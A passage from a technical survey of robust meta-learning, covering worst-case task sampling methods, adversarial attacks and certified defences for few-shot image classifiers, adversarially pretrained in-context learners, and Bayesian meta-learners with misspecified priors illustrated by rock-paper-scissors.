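For a given θ, the best ξ is the cut-off between the worst fraction and the rest. In the example, ξ = 7 gives 7 + (1 + 2 + 3)/(0.3 × 10) = 9. Wang and colleagues' method, DR-MAML, approximates this in four steps:

1. Sample a batch of tasks and adapt to each one.
2. Measure the losses on the query sets.
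3. Estimate the cut-off from these losses.
4. Update the initial weights using only the tasks above it.

Tail risk also equals the highest average loss that an adversary could cause by changing the task frequencies, if no task may become more than 1/q times as common as before. With q = 0.3, the share of scissors-lovers in the rock-paper-scissors pool could rise from 5% to at most 16.7%. Always playing paper would still earn 0.2 a round against the worst 30% of opponents, so it would score better than uniform play on this objective. Protecting against a complete switch to scissors-lovers requires q ≤ 0.05.

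In the sinusoid test, Wang and colleagues trained DR-MAML on the worst 30% of tasks. Its average error was 0.89 and its worst error was 2.91 with 5 points, compared with 0.54 and 1.70 with 10 points. Its worst errors were close to TR-MAML's, and its average errors were lower than those of both TR-MAML and MAML. Their table lists TR-MAML's worst 5-point error as 2.28 instead of the original 2.82, probably because two digits were swapped. The lower figure would make TR-MAML seem clearly better in the worst case.

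On Omniglot, the results were less favourable to DR-MAML. In the 20-way 1-shot problems, DR-MAML and TR-MAML had almost the same average accuracy on test alphabets, at 74.6% and 74.3%. But TR-MAML was more accurate on the worst alphabet (58.4% to 51.0%) and even on the worst half of the alphabets (68.5% to 66.4%), which was what DR-MAML had trained for. On mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, DR-MAML scored highest on every measure. Its worst test accuracy was 47.1%, compared with 45.9% for TR-MAML and 44.7% for MAML, but the test had only four tasks.

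Small batches are a problem for both objectives. A batch of 25 random tasks has only a 22% chance of including one of the hardest 1%, so the highest loss in a batch is a poor guide to the highest loss overall. Wang and colleagues describe TR-MAML as training on the worst task in each batch, but the original algorithm reduces this problem by carrying task weights over from batch to batch. DR-MAML does not carry weights over, and relies instead on a batch giving a better estimate of where the worst 30% begins than of the single worst loss. Even so, small batches underestimate the tail risk on average. In the sinusoid test, larger batches lowered DR-MAML's average error up to a point and then raised it. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to better estimates of the cut-off and the rise to less efficient optimisation. In classification they found no clear trend.

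In response to objections from researchers who had read the manuscript, Wang and colleagues argued that tail risk is easier to implement than the maximum, lets the user choose how cautious to be, and seldom reduces average performance. They also acknowledged that DR-MAML's guarantee of steady improvement assumes that losses vary continuously, whereas the accuracy of a few-shot classifier can take only a limited number of values. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover their image experiments.

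### A test with equal time and equal data

Choosing the hardest tasks takes extra work because the learner has to try every task in the batch before discarding most of them. Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2025), in *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification*, measured how much this selection helps when a model has to work out how a physical system behaves from a record of its inputs and outputs. They used a transformer with about 5.5 million parameters. It reads 400 steps of such a record and predicts 100 steps of a new one without changing its weights, so it adapts in context, as RL² does.

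After 100,000 ordinary updates, Rufolo and colleagues continued training in two ways for another 700,000. The standard version used 32 simulated systems per update. The tail-risk version generated 80 and trained on the 32 with the highest losses. They added the ordinary first phase because a new model's losses do not yet separate hard systems from easy ones.

They then gave the standard version more updates, first to match the tail-risk version's training time and then its number of generated systems. The table shows the average prediction error over 20,000 test systems, followed by the average over the worst 40%. Training used only white noise as the input signal, so the other two signals test performance on inputs unlike those in training.

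| Input signal | Standard, equal updates (17.3 hours) | Standard, equal time (29 hours) | Standard, equal data (40 hours) | Tail risk (29 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.088 / 0.173 | 0.075 / 0.141 | 0.065 / 0.121 | 0.070 / 0.129 |
| Sum of sine waves | 0.151 / 0.292 | 0.132 / 0.253 | 0.119 / 0.232 | 0.130 / 0.240 |
| Random switching between two values | 0.232 / 0.604 | 0.342 / 0.810 | 0.365 / 0.854 | 0.223 / 0.547 |

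With the same number of updates, tail-risk training does better in every comparison, on average as well as in the tail. With the same amount of time, it is only slightly better on the first two signals. With the same amount of data, standard training does better on both of those signals, even among the hardest systems. If generating tasks takes up most of the resources, standard training on all the generated tasks may be the better choice, at least when the test tasks resemble the training tasks.

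On the switching signal, by contrast, extra standard training made the model much worse, which Rufolo and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the training distribution. After 700,000 updates, the standard model was almost as good as the tail-risk model, with an average error of 0.232 against 0.223, so stopping earlier would have avoided most of the damage. The researchers did not train the tail-risk model for as long, so it is unclear whether it would have overfitted too.

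The size of the tail also mattered. Training on the worst 32 of 160 systems reduced the tail error for the switching signal to 0.492 but raised the average error to 0.252. Rufolo and colleagues found that training on the worst 40% worked best in most of their tests, and warned that training on a badly chosen fraction can work less well than ordinary training.

### Predicting which tasks are hard

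A cheaper way to find hard tasks is to predict their losses. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, train a small second model for this. It learns from earlier training steps, using the losses and a list of numbers that describes each task, such as a sine wave's amplitude and phase. At each step, the method samples a large set of candidate tasks and gives each one the score

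score = γ₀ · predicted loss + γ₁ · uncertainty of the prediction

The learner then trains on the tasks with the highest scores, and its measured losses on them become new data for the predictor. The uncertainty term directs some of the training to tasks whose predicted losses are highly uncertain.

The predictions are always slightly out of date because each update changes the learner. Wang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small update leaves the order of difficulty of a given set of tasks unchanged with high probability. The permitted step size shrinks with the smallest gap between any two losses, so this condition is hard to meet with a large set of similar tasks. But swapping two tasks of nearly equal difficulty does little harm. The predictor's own error is a larger concern. In the sinusoid test, the correlation between predicted and measured losses was between 0.4 and 0.8, and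 it fell during training. Wang and colleagues think it fell because the differences between tasks shrank as the learner improved.

Even with these rough predictions, the method was among the three with the lowest average and tail errors in the same test. It added 14% to the running time of ordinary training, while measuring the losses of twice as many tasks and keeping the worst half added 50%. But results got worse when the candidate set was eight times as large as the training batch, probably because training concentrated on a few small regions of the task range.

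In larger tests, Wang and colleagues took CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, and trained it for 5-way 1-shot classification on six variants of the ImageNet photo collection. They compared eight training methods over ten runs. Predictive sampling had the highest accuracy on every dataset, on average and in the worst 10%, 30% and 50% of problems. Compared with ordinary training, it gained 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points in the worst 10% and 0.4 to 1.7 points on average. On ImageNet-S, accuracy in the worst 10% was 82.6% with ordinary training, 83.9% when the method measured every loss, and 84.9% with predictive sampling. Measuring every loss increased running time by 33%, while predictive sampling increased it by 1%.

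Wang and colleagues say predicted losses work better than measured ones because prediction lets them search more candidates, while the uncertainty term stops training from returning to the same few tasks. The method also helped in ordinary fine-tuning, where they treated each labelled image as a task. They tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-A, a collection outside the training distribution. Accuracy in the worst 10% rose from 15.4% to 18.4%, and average accuracy from 49.9% to 51.1%. Measuring every loss instead reduced the average to 48.4%. In reinforcement learning, better worst-case results more often came with a lower average.

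### Generating a harder distribution

TR-MAML needs a finite list of tasks to weight, but amplitudes and phases vary continuously. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, replace the list of weights with a neural network that generates tasks. Their method, AR-MAML, starts with a simple distribution p₀, such as equal probability for every combination of amplitude and phase. A normalizing flow, which is a series of reversible transformations, turns it into a new distribution p_φ. The learner and the generator then pursue opposite goals:

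minimise over θ, maximise over φ: average loss on tasks from p_φ, subject to KL(p₀ ‖ p_φ) ≤ δ

The KL divergence measures how far the generated distribution has moved from the original, p₀. It becomes very large if the generator almost stops producing tasks that were common in p₀, so the limit δ keeps those tasks in training. In practice, AR-MAML subtracts a penalty of λ times the divergence from the generator's objective instead of enforcing δ exactly.

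Training alternates between the two networks. The learner takes a MAML step on a batch of generated tasks. The generator then raises the probability of tasks with above-average losses and lowers that of the others, while the penalty pulls its distribution back towards p₀. Without the penalty, the generator in the sinusoid test collapsed onto a narrow strip of amplitudes and phases, and the learner did badly on the original distribution. With the penalty, the generator gave more probability to amplitudes between 3 and 5 and phases between 0 and 1.

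Wang and colleagues tested the learners on both the original distribution and the generator's distribution at the end of training. The table shows the 5-point sinusoid errors when p₀ was uniform.

| Method | Original, average | Original, worst half | Generated, average | Generated, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.499 | 0.858 | 0.508 | 0.883 |
| TR-MAML | 0.539 | 0.868 | 0.548 | 0.879 |
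| DR-MAML | 0.479 | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.836 |
| AR-MAML | 0.459 | 0.782 | 0.405 | 0.671 |

AR-MAML has the lowest error in every column. Its lead on the original distribution is better evidence than its lead on the generated one, because only AR-MAML had trained on tasks from the generator. The generated tasks were also not much harder than the original ones. MAML's average error rose by less than 2% on them, and AR-MAML's fell. When p₀ was a normal distribution, every method did better on the generated tasks than on the original ones.

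Tests on simulated pendulums gave similar but smaller differences. With a normal p₀, DR-MAML had a slightly lower average error than AR-MAML on the original distribution (0.574 versus 0.586), while AR-MAML had a lower error than DR-MAML on the generated one (0.635 versus 0.660).

AR-MAML also needs each task to be specified by a few numbers. Amplitude and phase are enough to create a new sine wave, and mass and length are enough for a pendulum. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that few-shot image classification often has no such description. For example, there is no obvious way to produce a new alphabet by adjusting a few numbers.

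## What do adversarially trained few-shot classifiers resist?

Worst-case training over tasks gives no guarantee against an adversary who alters the inputs rather than the task. For example, changing every pixel of a cat photograph by an amount too small to notice can make a classifier that tells cats from dogs label it a dog. The training method Adversarial Querying gives few-shot classifiers some resistance to such changes, but makes them much less accurate on unaltered inputs. It does not address attackers who alter the examples that a model adapts on. Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 shows that resistance to altered inputs can carry over to new tasks if those tasks share enough structure with the training tasks.

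### Attacks on query images

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) tested three ordinary meta-learners against projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly changes an image's pixels to raise the classifier's loss while keeping each pixel within a fixed limit of its original value. The attack used 20 steps and a limit of 8/255 of the brightness range. With five examples per class from Mini-ImageNet, the three models classified between 70.2% and 78.1% of clean query images correctly. Under attack, all three scored 0%. These problems normally have five classes, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 20% even under attack.

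Adversarial Querying brings the attack into the outer loop of training. Write S for the support set, A(θ, S) for the weights after adapting to it, and x for a query image with label y. The method solves

minimise over θ: average over S and (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of L(A(θ, S); x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the change to the image and ε its size limit. Each training iteration has four steps:

1. Sample support and query images.
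2. Adapt the model to the clean support images.
3. Alter the query images to raise the adapted model's loss as far as possible.
4. Update θ to lower that loss, taking the gradient through the adaptation in step 2.

Goldblum and colleagues attack only the query images during training so that the query loss measures accuracy on altered images after adapting to clean ones. Altering only the support images would instead train for accuracy on clean images. Altering both doubles the number of attacks to compute, and it brought little benefit. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, MAML scored 23.1% under attack when training altered only the query images and 22.6% when it altered both. Even when only the query images are altered, an attack of n steps multiplies the number of gradient steps in training by n + 1.

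The main comparison, again on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, used R2-D2, a meta-learner that keeps its image features fixed and fits only a final linear layer to the support set.

| Method | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| R2-D2, ordinary training | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| R2-D2, Adversarial Querying | 57.9% | 31.5% |
| Adversarially trained transfer learning | 39.1% | 25.3% |
| ADML | 47.8% | 18.5% |

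Adversarial Querying has the highest accuracy under attack, but that accuracy is only 11.5 points above that of a classifier that ignores the image, and the method loses 15 points on clean images. The transfer-learning model has the same architecture but learned its features through adversarial training on all the training classes at once, without training for adaptation. Training for adaptation seems to help, although less consistently with a single example per class. In that setting, ProtoNet, another of the three meta-learners, scored 18.1% under attack with transfer learning and 17.7% with Adversarial Querying, both below 20%.

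ADML, an earlier variant of MAML introduced in *Adversarial Meta-Learning* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018), was designed to handle both clean and altered images. It adapts one copy of the model to altered support images and tests it on clean query images, and does the reverse with a second copy. Yin and colleagues reported 43.0% accuracy on altered query images after adapting to one clean example per class, but they altered the query images with a single gradient step. When Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt ADML and used a much stronger 20-step attack, it scored 16.6% in the 1-shot setting. Their version was also much less accurate on clean images (26.7%, compared with 48.0% in the original), so the stronger attack may not explain the whole difference.

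### Why adapting more carefully is not enough

Using adversarial training only when an ordinary meta-learner adapts to a new task would take less computation. Goldblum and colleagues tried this with MAML on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.3% to 32.5%. A few images per class are probably too few to learn features that resist attack. On Omniglot, which is much easier, the same approach raised accuracy under attack from 82.3% to 87.9%, but Adversarial Querying reached 95.9% without adversarial training at test time.

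If the outer loop has already produced robust features, ordinary adaptation mostly preserves them. *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary and adversarial adaptation for a MAML model trained against attacks only in its outer loop. Accuracy under attack was 22.9% with ordinary adaptation and 23.5% with adversarial adaptation. Adapting fewer weights also helped. When Goldblum and colleagues adapted only MAML's last layer, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 40.1% on clean images and from 23.1% to 25.2% on attacked ones.

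Adversarial Querying trains only on the loss from altered query images. Wang and colleagues instead minimise

clean loss + γ · loss under attack

so Adversarial Querying corresponds to an extremely large γ. Compared with γ = 0.2, it gained about 2 points under attack and lost 11 on clean images. A version with an additional training task on unlabelled images beat Adversarial Querying by about 2 points under attack and 9 points on clean images. Some of the accuracy that Adversarial Querying gives up is therefore recoverable.

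*Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples* (2022) reports far larger gains over earlier methods, roughly 31 to 40 points under attack on 5-shot problems from CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs. The method is much faster because it never trains on altered images. In the comparison, the model adapts using the unlabelled query images as well as the support set, so the results don't apply directly to a learner that has only the support set. Many defences that need little compute have also looked strong at first and later failed against better attacks.

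### Corrupting the support set

Few-shot learners are also vulnerable through the support set, where a handful of altered images can affect every later prediction. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, designed an attack that alters several support images together:

maximise over δ: average over (x, y) of L(A(θ, S + δ); x, y)

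Here δ is inside A, so the attacker has to take gradients through adaptation. In Adversarial Querying, δ is outside A and S is always clean, so the method does not train against this attack.

Oldewage and colleagues attacked Simple CNAPs, a meta-learner that computes its settings for a new task directly from the support set. They altered 20% of the support images in each class by at most 5% of the brightness range. They also tried a simpler "swap" attack, in which they altered images to fool the already adapted classifier and then put them into the support set. The table shows accuracy on query images not used to design the attack.

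| Dataset | Clean support set | Swap attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 42.8% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 51.8% | 13.5% |
| MNIST | 90.3% | 85.8% | 68.9% |

The joint attack does much more damage, but it depends on detailed knowledge of the model. In a test on CIFAR-100 with larger changes to half the support images, it reduced accuracy from 54.5% to 3.6% on the model it was designed for. On a similar model with a different feature extractor, the same images reduced accuracy only from 40.1% to 28.9%, about as much as the swap attack did. None of the researchers' attempts to make the joint attack transfer better gave it a significant advantage over the swap attack.

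Some defences against this kind of attack come with proofs. *FCert* (2024) measures the distance from a test image to each support image in a class, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. Suppose the distances for five support images are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Without the highest and lowest, the average is 3.33. An attacker who can replace one image with anything can move this average only to between 2.67 and 3.67, whereas a replacement at distance 100 would raise the ordinary average from 3.2 to more than 22. If no permitted replacement can bring another class closer than the predicted one, the prediction is certain to stay the same. The bound is tight, meaning that some attack can change the prediction by altering one more image than the bound allows.

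*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to models such as CLIP by also comparing the test image with a written label for each class. An attacker who controls only support images cannot change that comparison. On Tiered-ImageNet, another photo dataset, the method guaranteed correct answers for 92% of test images when an attacker could alter any three support images, compared with 70% for FCert.

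Both methods need enough of the support set to be genuine. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) describes a similar limit for transformers that learn in context. Longer inputs can improve robustness when the attacker alters a fixed number of examples, but not when they alter a fixed proportion. In a game, the opponent produces all the behaviour that the learner adapts to, and may fake a style of play throughout.

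### Robustness through in-context learning

Transformers that learn in context don't update their weights for a new task, so any robustness has to come from pretraining. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, analysed a one-layer transformer with simplified, linear attention. As in Adversarial Querying, the model receives clean labelled examples and then classifies an altered query. Each training task has one feature that strongly indicates the label and many that indicate it weakly. The strong feature's position varies between tasks, so the model has to find it from the examples.

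Suppose a strong feature is r times as large as a weak one, and the attacker can change every feature by about the size of a weak one. After ordinary pretraining, a strong feature counts r times as much as a weak one, so r weak features together can match it. Adversarial pretraining makes the model weight each feature by its size, so a strong feature counts r² times as much. Ignoring constant factors, the ordinary model becomes vulnerable when there are more than r weak features per strong one, while the adversarially trained model remains robust up to about r² weak features per strong one. If strong features measure 160 brightness levels and weak ones 8, r is 20 and the limits are 20 and 400.

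Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved a stronger result for deeper linear transformers. An input with label y = ±1 has the form

x = y U a, with a drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ

The matrix U is a random rotation or reflection that differs from task to task, while μ and Σ stay the same. After adversarial pretraining on T tasks with N examples each, the model's error on attacked inputs from a new task satisfies, with high probability,

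error under attack − lowest possible error under attack ≤ constant · (1/√T + 1/N)

The lowest possible error is the error of the best classifier for the task, including classifiers that know U. The theorem requires a deep enough network, an attack too small to cancel the mean μ, and training that finds the best weights within a fixed size limit. More training tasks shrink the first term and more examples shrink the second, so the bound approaches zero only if both increase.

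Ordinary pretraining generally leaves a gap that no amount of data can close. The best classifier weights the inputs by

U (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the size of the attack. At τ = 0, the classifier relies heavily on features that vary little, even if their average size is small enough for an attacker to reverse. A larger τ shifts the weight towards features with a large average size. The model can infer U from clean examples, but only adversarial pretraining teaches it the right τ.

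The image experiments are less conclusive. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then on attacked images. The first two rows are from Kumano and colleagues' one-layer model. The other two are from six-layer transformers with standard attention, which Kumano tested on classes absent from training.

| Dataset | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
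| CIFAR-10 | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4% / 27.6% | 67.0% / 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0% / 23.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

Adversarial pretraining helps on every dataset. But each problem has only two classes, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%. The CIFAR-10 result is below that, and the Tiny ImageNet result is barely above it. Robustness can also require more examples. In Kumano's setting, one example is enough to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error on clean inputs, but under attack the number needed grows with the square root of the input's dimension.

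### Small changes within familiar tasks

All the defences against altered queries assume a limit on how much an attacker can change a query. In Kumano and colleagues' one-layer model, if training allows large enough changes, the best solution is to output zero for every input. Adversarial Querying has no proof of robustness even within its limit, because projected gradient descent only approximates the worst change. Its results show resistance only to the attacks it was tested against.

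The test tasks also have to resemble the training tasks. Adversarial Querying minimises an average over training tasks, and its test classes, although new, came from the same image collections. Kumano's theorem covers new values of U but not new values of μ or Σ. A shift in the tasks needs a different kind of bound. *Provable Adversarial Robustness in In-Context Learning* (Zhang, 2026) derives one such bound for a simple linear transformer. It limits the average loss when the distribution of regression tasks moves by at most a distance ρ, and the number of extra examples needed to maintain performance grows with ρ². Zhang's analysis does not include attacks on the inputs.

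In rock-paper-scissors, a small change to the input would be like a rock-lover slightly changing its habits after the learner has adapted. If the rock-lover can change the probability of each move by at most 5 percentage points, its best option is to play rock 55% of the time and scissors 25%. A learner that always plays paper then earns 0.3 a round instead of 0.4. To become a scissors-lover, the rock-lover would have to change some probabilities by 40 points, and the learner would then lose 0.4 a round by playing paper.

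## How does a Bayesian meta-learner cope when its prior over opponents is wrong?

A Bayesian learner's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible opponents before it sees them play. Meta-training produces an approximately Bayesian learner whose prior is the opponent pool, so a change in the mix of opponents makes the prior wrong. If the prior assigns the actual opponent some probability, the learner can correct itself, though perhaps too late in a short match. If the prior assigns it none, the learner may never find the right reply. Designers can train for the worst prior instead of the most likely one, or teach the learner to be cautious with unfamiliar opponents. Both approaches help most when the opponent keeps to one strategy.

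### The training pool as a prior

RL² has no component that calculates a probability for each opponent. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, explain why agents of this kind still come to act as if they did. Suppose that opponent θ has frequency p(θ) in the training pool. Training on average return solves

maximise over π: Σ_θ p(θ) · (expected return of π against θ)

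The agent sees only the history h of the match so far, so it has to act in the same way against every opponent that could have produced h. Among all training matches that reach h, the share in which the opponent is θ equals

p(θ | h) = p(θ) p(h | θ) / Σ_θ′ p(θ′) p(h | θ′)

where p(h | θ) is the probability that θ makes the moves in h. This is Bayes' rule, and the shares are the posterior. After h, the highest average return therefore comes from the action that does best against opponents weighted by the posterior, including the value of anything the action reveals for later rounds. A policy that chooses this way after every history is called Bayes-optimal. A network that reached the maximum of the training objective would have to behave like this, whatever it computed internally.

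Real networks only approximate the maximum. The Gittins index is Bayes-optimal for slot machines when play never ends and later rewards count for less. RL² matched it on five machines but fell short of it on 50. The approximation is probably worst after rare histories. In the pool of 90% rock-lovers, 5% paper-lovers and 5% scissors-lovers, about 3 matches in 10,000 begin with ten scissors in a row. Without the scissors-lovers, about one in ten million do. Bayes' rule still gives a posterior after such an opening, but if the opening never occurred in training, the network was not trained to act on that posterior.

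### Learning beliefs about other agents

An agent can also learn to represent its beliefs explicitly. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MeLIBA, a method for games with other agents. It starts from a prior over the other agents' policies and aims to maximize average return within a single game, so any reward the agent loses while learning about the others lowers that return.

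MeLIBA has three networks. An encoder reads the history and outputs a belief, in the form of a mean and a variance for each of several hidden variables. Some of these variables describe the other agent's "character", which stays the same throughout the game. The rest describe its "mental state", which can change with every move and might, for example, count how often the learner has cooperated. A decoder uses the hidden variables to predict the other agent's future moves. The encoder and decoder train together to maximise

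log-probability of the other agent's actual future moves − KL(new belief ‖ previous belief)

The second term discourages sudden changes of belief. The third network, the policy, receives the state of the game and the means and variances. The variances let it act differently when the belief is uncertain.

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested MeLIBA on 13 rounds of Chicken. A player who goes straight while the other swerves gets 8 points, and the other gets 0. If both swerve, each gets 1, and if neither does, each loses 1. The opponent was one of three programs. One swerves after the learner has swerved once, another after two swerves in a row, and the third after three. The Bayes-optimal policy swerves until the opponent does too, which reveals the program. From then on, it swerves just often enough to make the opponent swerve next, then goes straight to score 8. MeLIBA and RL² both quickly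 learned this policy. A version of MeLIBA without the "mental state" did not, because it could not count the swerves. LIOM, an earlier method that gives its policy a random sample from the belief instead of the mean and variance, did even worse.

The second test was a cooperative game in which two agents carry coloured coins to matching banks on a 10 × 10 grid. One partner collects only the first colour, another only the second, and a third alternates. MeLIBA averaged a return of 10.1, compared with 7.7 for RL² and 1.3 for a policy that did not adapt. LIOM scored 10.2, so using a sample did not lower the return here. Zintgraf and colleagues could identify the partner's type almost perfectly from MeLIBA's hidden variables, but less reliably from RL²'s internal state. An agent apparently learns more about its partner by predicting the partner's moves than from reward alone.

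In both games, MeLIBA was tested with the same programs as in training, at the same frequencies. Its prior was therefore correct, so the results measure how well it uses a correct prior and don't show how it copes with a wrong one.

### Three scissors in a row

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to work out the effect of a bad prior by hand. A scissors-lover plays scissors with probability 0.6 and the other two types with probability 0.2, so each scissors triples the weight of the scissors-lover relative to the others. After n scissors in a row, a learner that started with the 90/5/5 prior has the weights

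rock-lover : paper-lover : scissors-lover = 0.9 : 0.05 : 0.05 × 3ⁿ

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the posterior probabilities p_R, p_P and p_S. The expected payoff is 0.4(p_R − p_S) for paper, 0.4(p_S − p_P) for rock and 0.4(p_P − p_R) for scissors. The learner observes the opponent's move whatever it plays, so experimenting gives it no extra information, and the move with the highest expected payoff is Bayes-optimal.

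| Scissors in a row | p_R | p_P | p_S | Payoff of paper | Payoff of rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.340 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.045 | 0.136 | 0.273 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.643 | 0.036 | 0.321 | 0.129 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 0.391 | 0.022 | 0.587 | −0.078 | 0.226 |

If the opponent opens with three scissors, the learner switches from paper to rock after the third, but a real scissors-lover opens this way only 21.6% of the time. In general, the learner switches once it has seen about three more scissors than rocks. Against a scissors-lover, this lead grows by an average of 0.4 a round, so the learner takes about 7.5 rounds to switch and loses about 3 points in that time. This delay is the best compromise if one opponent in twenty is a scissors-lover, but it loses points needlessly if all of them are.

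With a uniform prior, seeing scissors once is enough to make rock the best reply. The posterior becomes 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and rock has an expected payoff of 0.16, compared with −0.16 for paper. But switching this readily lowers the learner's payoff against the original pool. Over the first two rounds, the learner with the 90/5/5 prior plays paper twice and earns an average total of 0.68. The learner with the uniform prior has to guess in the first round and counters the move it has just seen in the second, for an average total of 0.16.

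Now suppose that the training pool contained 95% rock-lovers, 5% paper-lovers and no scissors-lovers. Observing scissors doesn't change the posterior, because both types play scissors equally often. With p_S = 0, rock has an expected payoff of −0.4p_P, which is never positive, so the learner never plays it, although rock would earn 0.4 a round against a scissors-lover. Against that opponent, the learner loses 0.4 a round while it plays paper. If the opponent plays several more papers than rocks, the posterior shifts to paper-lover, and the learner switches to scissors and breaks even.

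### What a small error can cost

In a long match, a prior that gives the true opponent even a little weight is usually good enough, because the evidence eventually outweighs it. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, asked how much a slightly wrong prior can cost in a short one. They analysed Thompson sampling, a common Bayesian method that draws one possible environment at random from the posterior in each round and takes the action that would be best in it. If P is the true prior and P′ the learner's prior, then

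|R(P, TS(P)) − R(P, TS(P′))| ≤ 2H² · TV(P, P′) · B

R(P, TS(P′)) is the average total reward of Thompson sampling with prior P′ when environments come from P. H is the number of rounds. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to the same event. For 90/5/5 and 94/5/1 it is 0.04, since they differ most on whether the opponent is a rock-lover. B is the largest gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions in one environment. In the rock-paper-scissors example it is 0.8, because payoffs range from −0.4 to 0.4.

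The proof compares a learner that has the right prior with one that has the wrong prior:

1. After the same history, each learner draws an environment from its own posterior. The distributions of their next actions therefore differ by at most the distance between the two posteriors.
2. Averaged over the histories that occur under P, the distance between the posteriors is at most twice the distance between the priors.
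3. Adding this up over H rounds, the distributions of whole matches differ by at most 2H · TV(P, P′).
4. A match that goes differently can cost at most B a round, or HB in total. Multiplying HB by the bound in step 3 gives the result.

The second step is the least obvious, because a single observation can push the posteriors much further apart. With the priors 90/5/5 and 94/5/1, observing one scissors increases the distance from 0.04 to 0.107, but only 22% of opponents from the true pool open with scissors. The distance falls to 0.015 after a rock, which opens 56% of matches, and to 0.036 after a paper. The average distance after the opening move is about 0.04, well below the limit of 0.08.

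With H = 10 and B = 1, a prior error of 0.01 can reduce reward by up to 2 units out of a possible 10. At an error of 0.05 the bound reaches 10, the most any learner could lose, so it provides no information. In general, this happens once the error reaches 1/(2H), which is only 0.005 for a match of 100 rounds. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which the loss is about H² · TV/2, a quarter of the bound. Their construction needs far more actions than rounds, so the loss is likely to be smaller in a game with three moves.

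An exactly Bayes-optimal learner is also less sensitive to a wrong prior than one that uses Thompson sampling. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the prior from P′ to P changes any policy's average return by at most H · TV. The best policy under P′ is therefore at most 2H · TV worse under P than the best policy for P. With ten rounds (H = 10) and a total variation distance (TV) of 0.01, this bound is 0.2, compared with 2 for Thompson sampling. This is encouraging for meta-trained agents because they approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, although the bound doesn't account for their approximation errors.

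Neither bound offers much protection against a deliberate shift. An adversary who sends only scissors-lovers to a learner with the 90/5/5 prior produces an error of 0.95. The bounds are more useful for judging how many training tasks a designer needs. For slot machines that either pay out or don't, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the number of tasks needed to estimate the prior grows with 1/TV², so halving the error takes about four times as many tasks. In their simulation of six machines with correlated payoffs, a learner that estimated both the averages and the correlations performed almost as well as Thompson sampling with the correct prior after 5,000 exploratory episodes, while one that estimated only the averages levelled off much lower.

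The analysis also assumes that the environment is chosen once and never changes. Suppose a learner with a uniform prior has played 20 rounds against a rock-lover and has seen about 12 rocks, 4 papers and 4 scissors. If the opponent becomes a scissors-lover, the scissors count will take about 20 more rounds to catch up with the rock count, and until then the learner keeps playing paper. The longer it has played against the first type, the longer it takes to adapt. A prior that allowed for switches would discount old observations, but the designer would have to know roughly how often opponents switch.

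### Preparing for the worst prior

When a designer doesn't know which opponents the learner will meet, one option is to prepare for the prior that makes the problem hardest. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a game in which one player chooses a policy π and the other, called nature, chooses a prior β over environments. For a learner in a competitive game, β gives the frequency of each type of opponent. Nature can choose any mixture here, though it could instead be restricted to an uncertainty set around the training pool.

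Let U(π, β) be the average return of π under β. For a fixed policy, this is a weighted average of its returns in the individual environments, so its graph is a straight line or a plane. The highest return possible under β is

U*(β) = max over π of U(π, β)

U* is convex because it is the maximum of many straight lines. Its value for a mixture of two priors is therefore never higher than the weighted average of its values for each. Intuitively, a learner does at least as well when it knows which of the two priors applies. The worst prior is the one that minimizes U*.

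If the policy player moves first, nature can respond with whichever single environment is worst for that policy. If nature moves first, the policy player can choose the best response to its prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference to the result,

max over π of min over β of U(π, β) = min over β of max over π of U(π, β)

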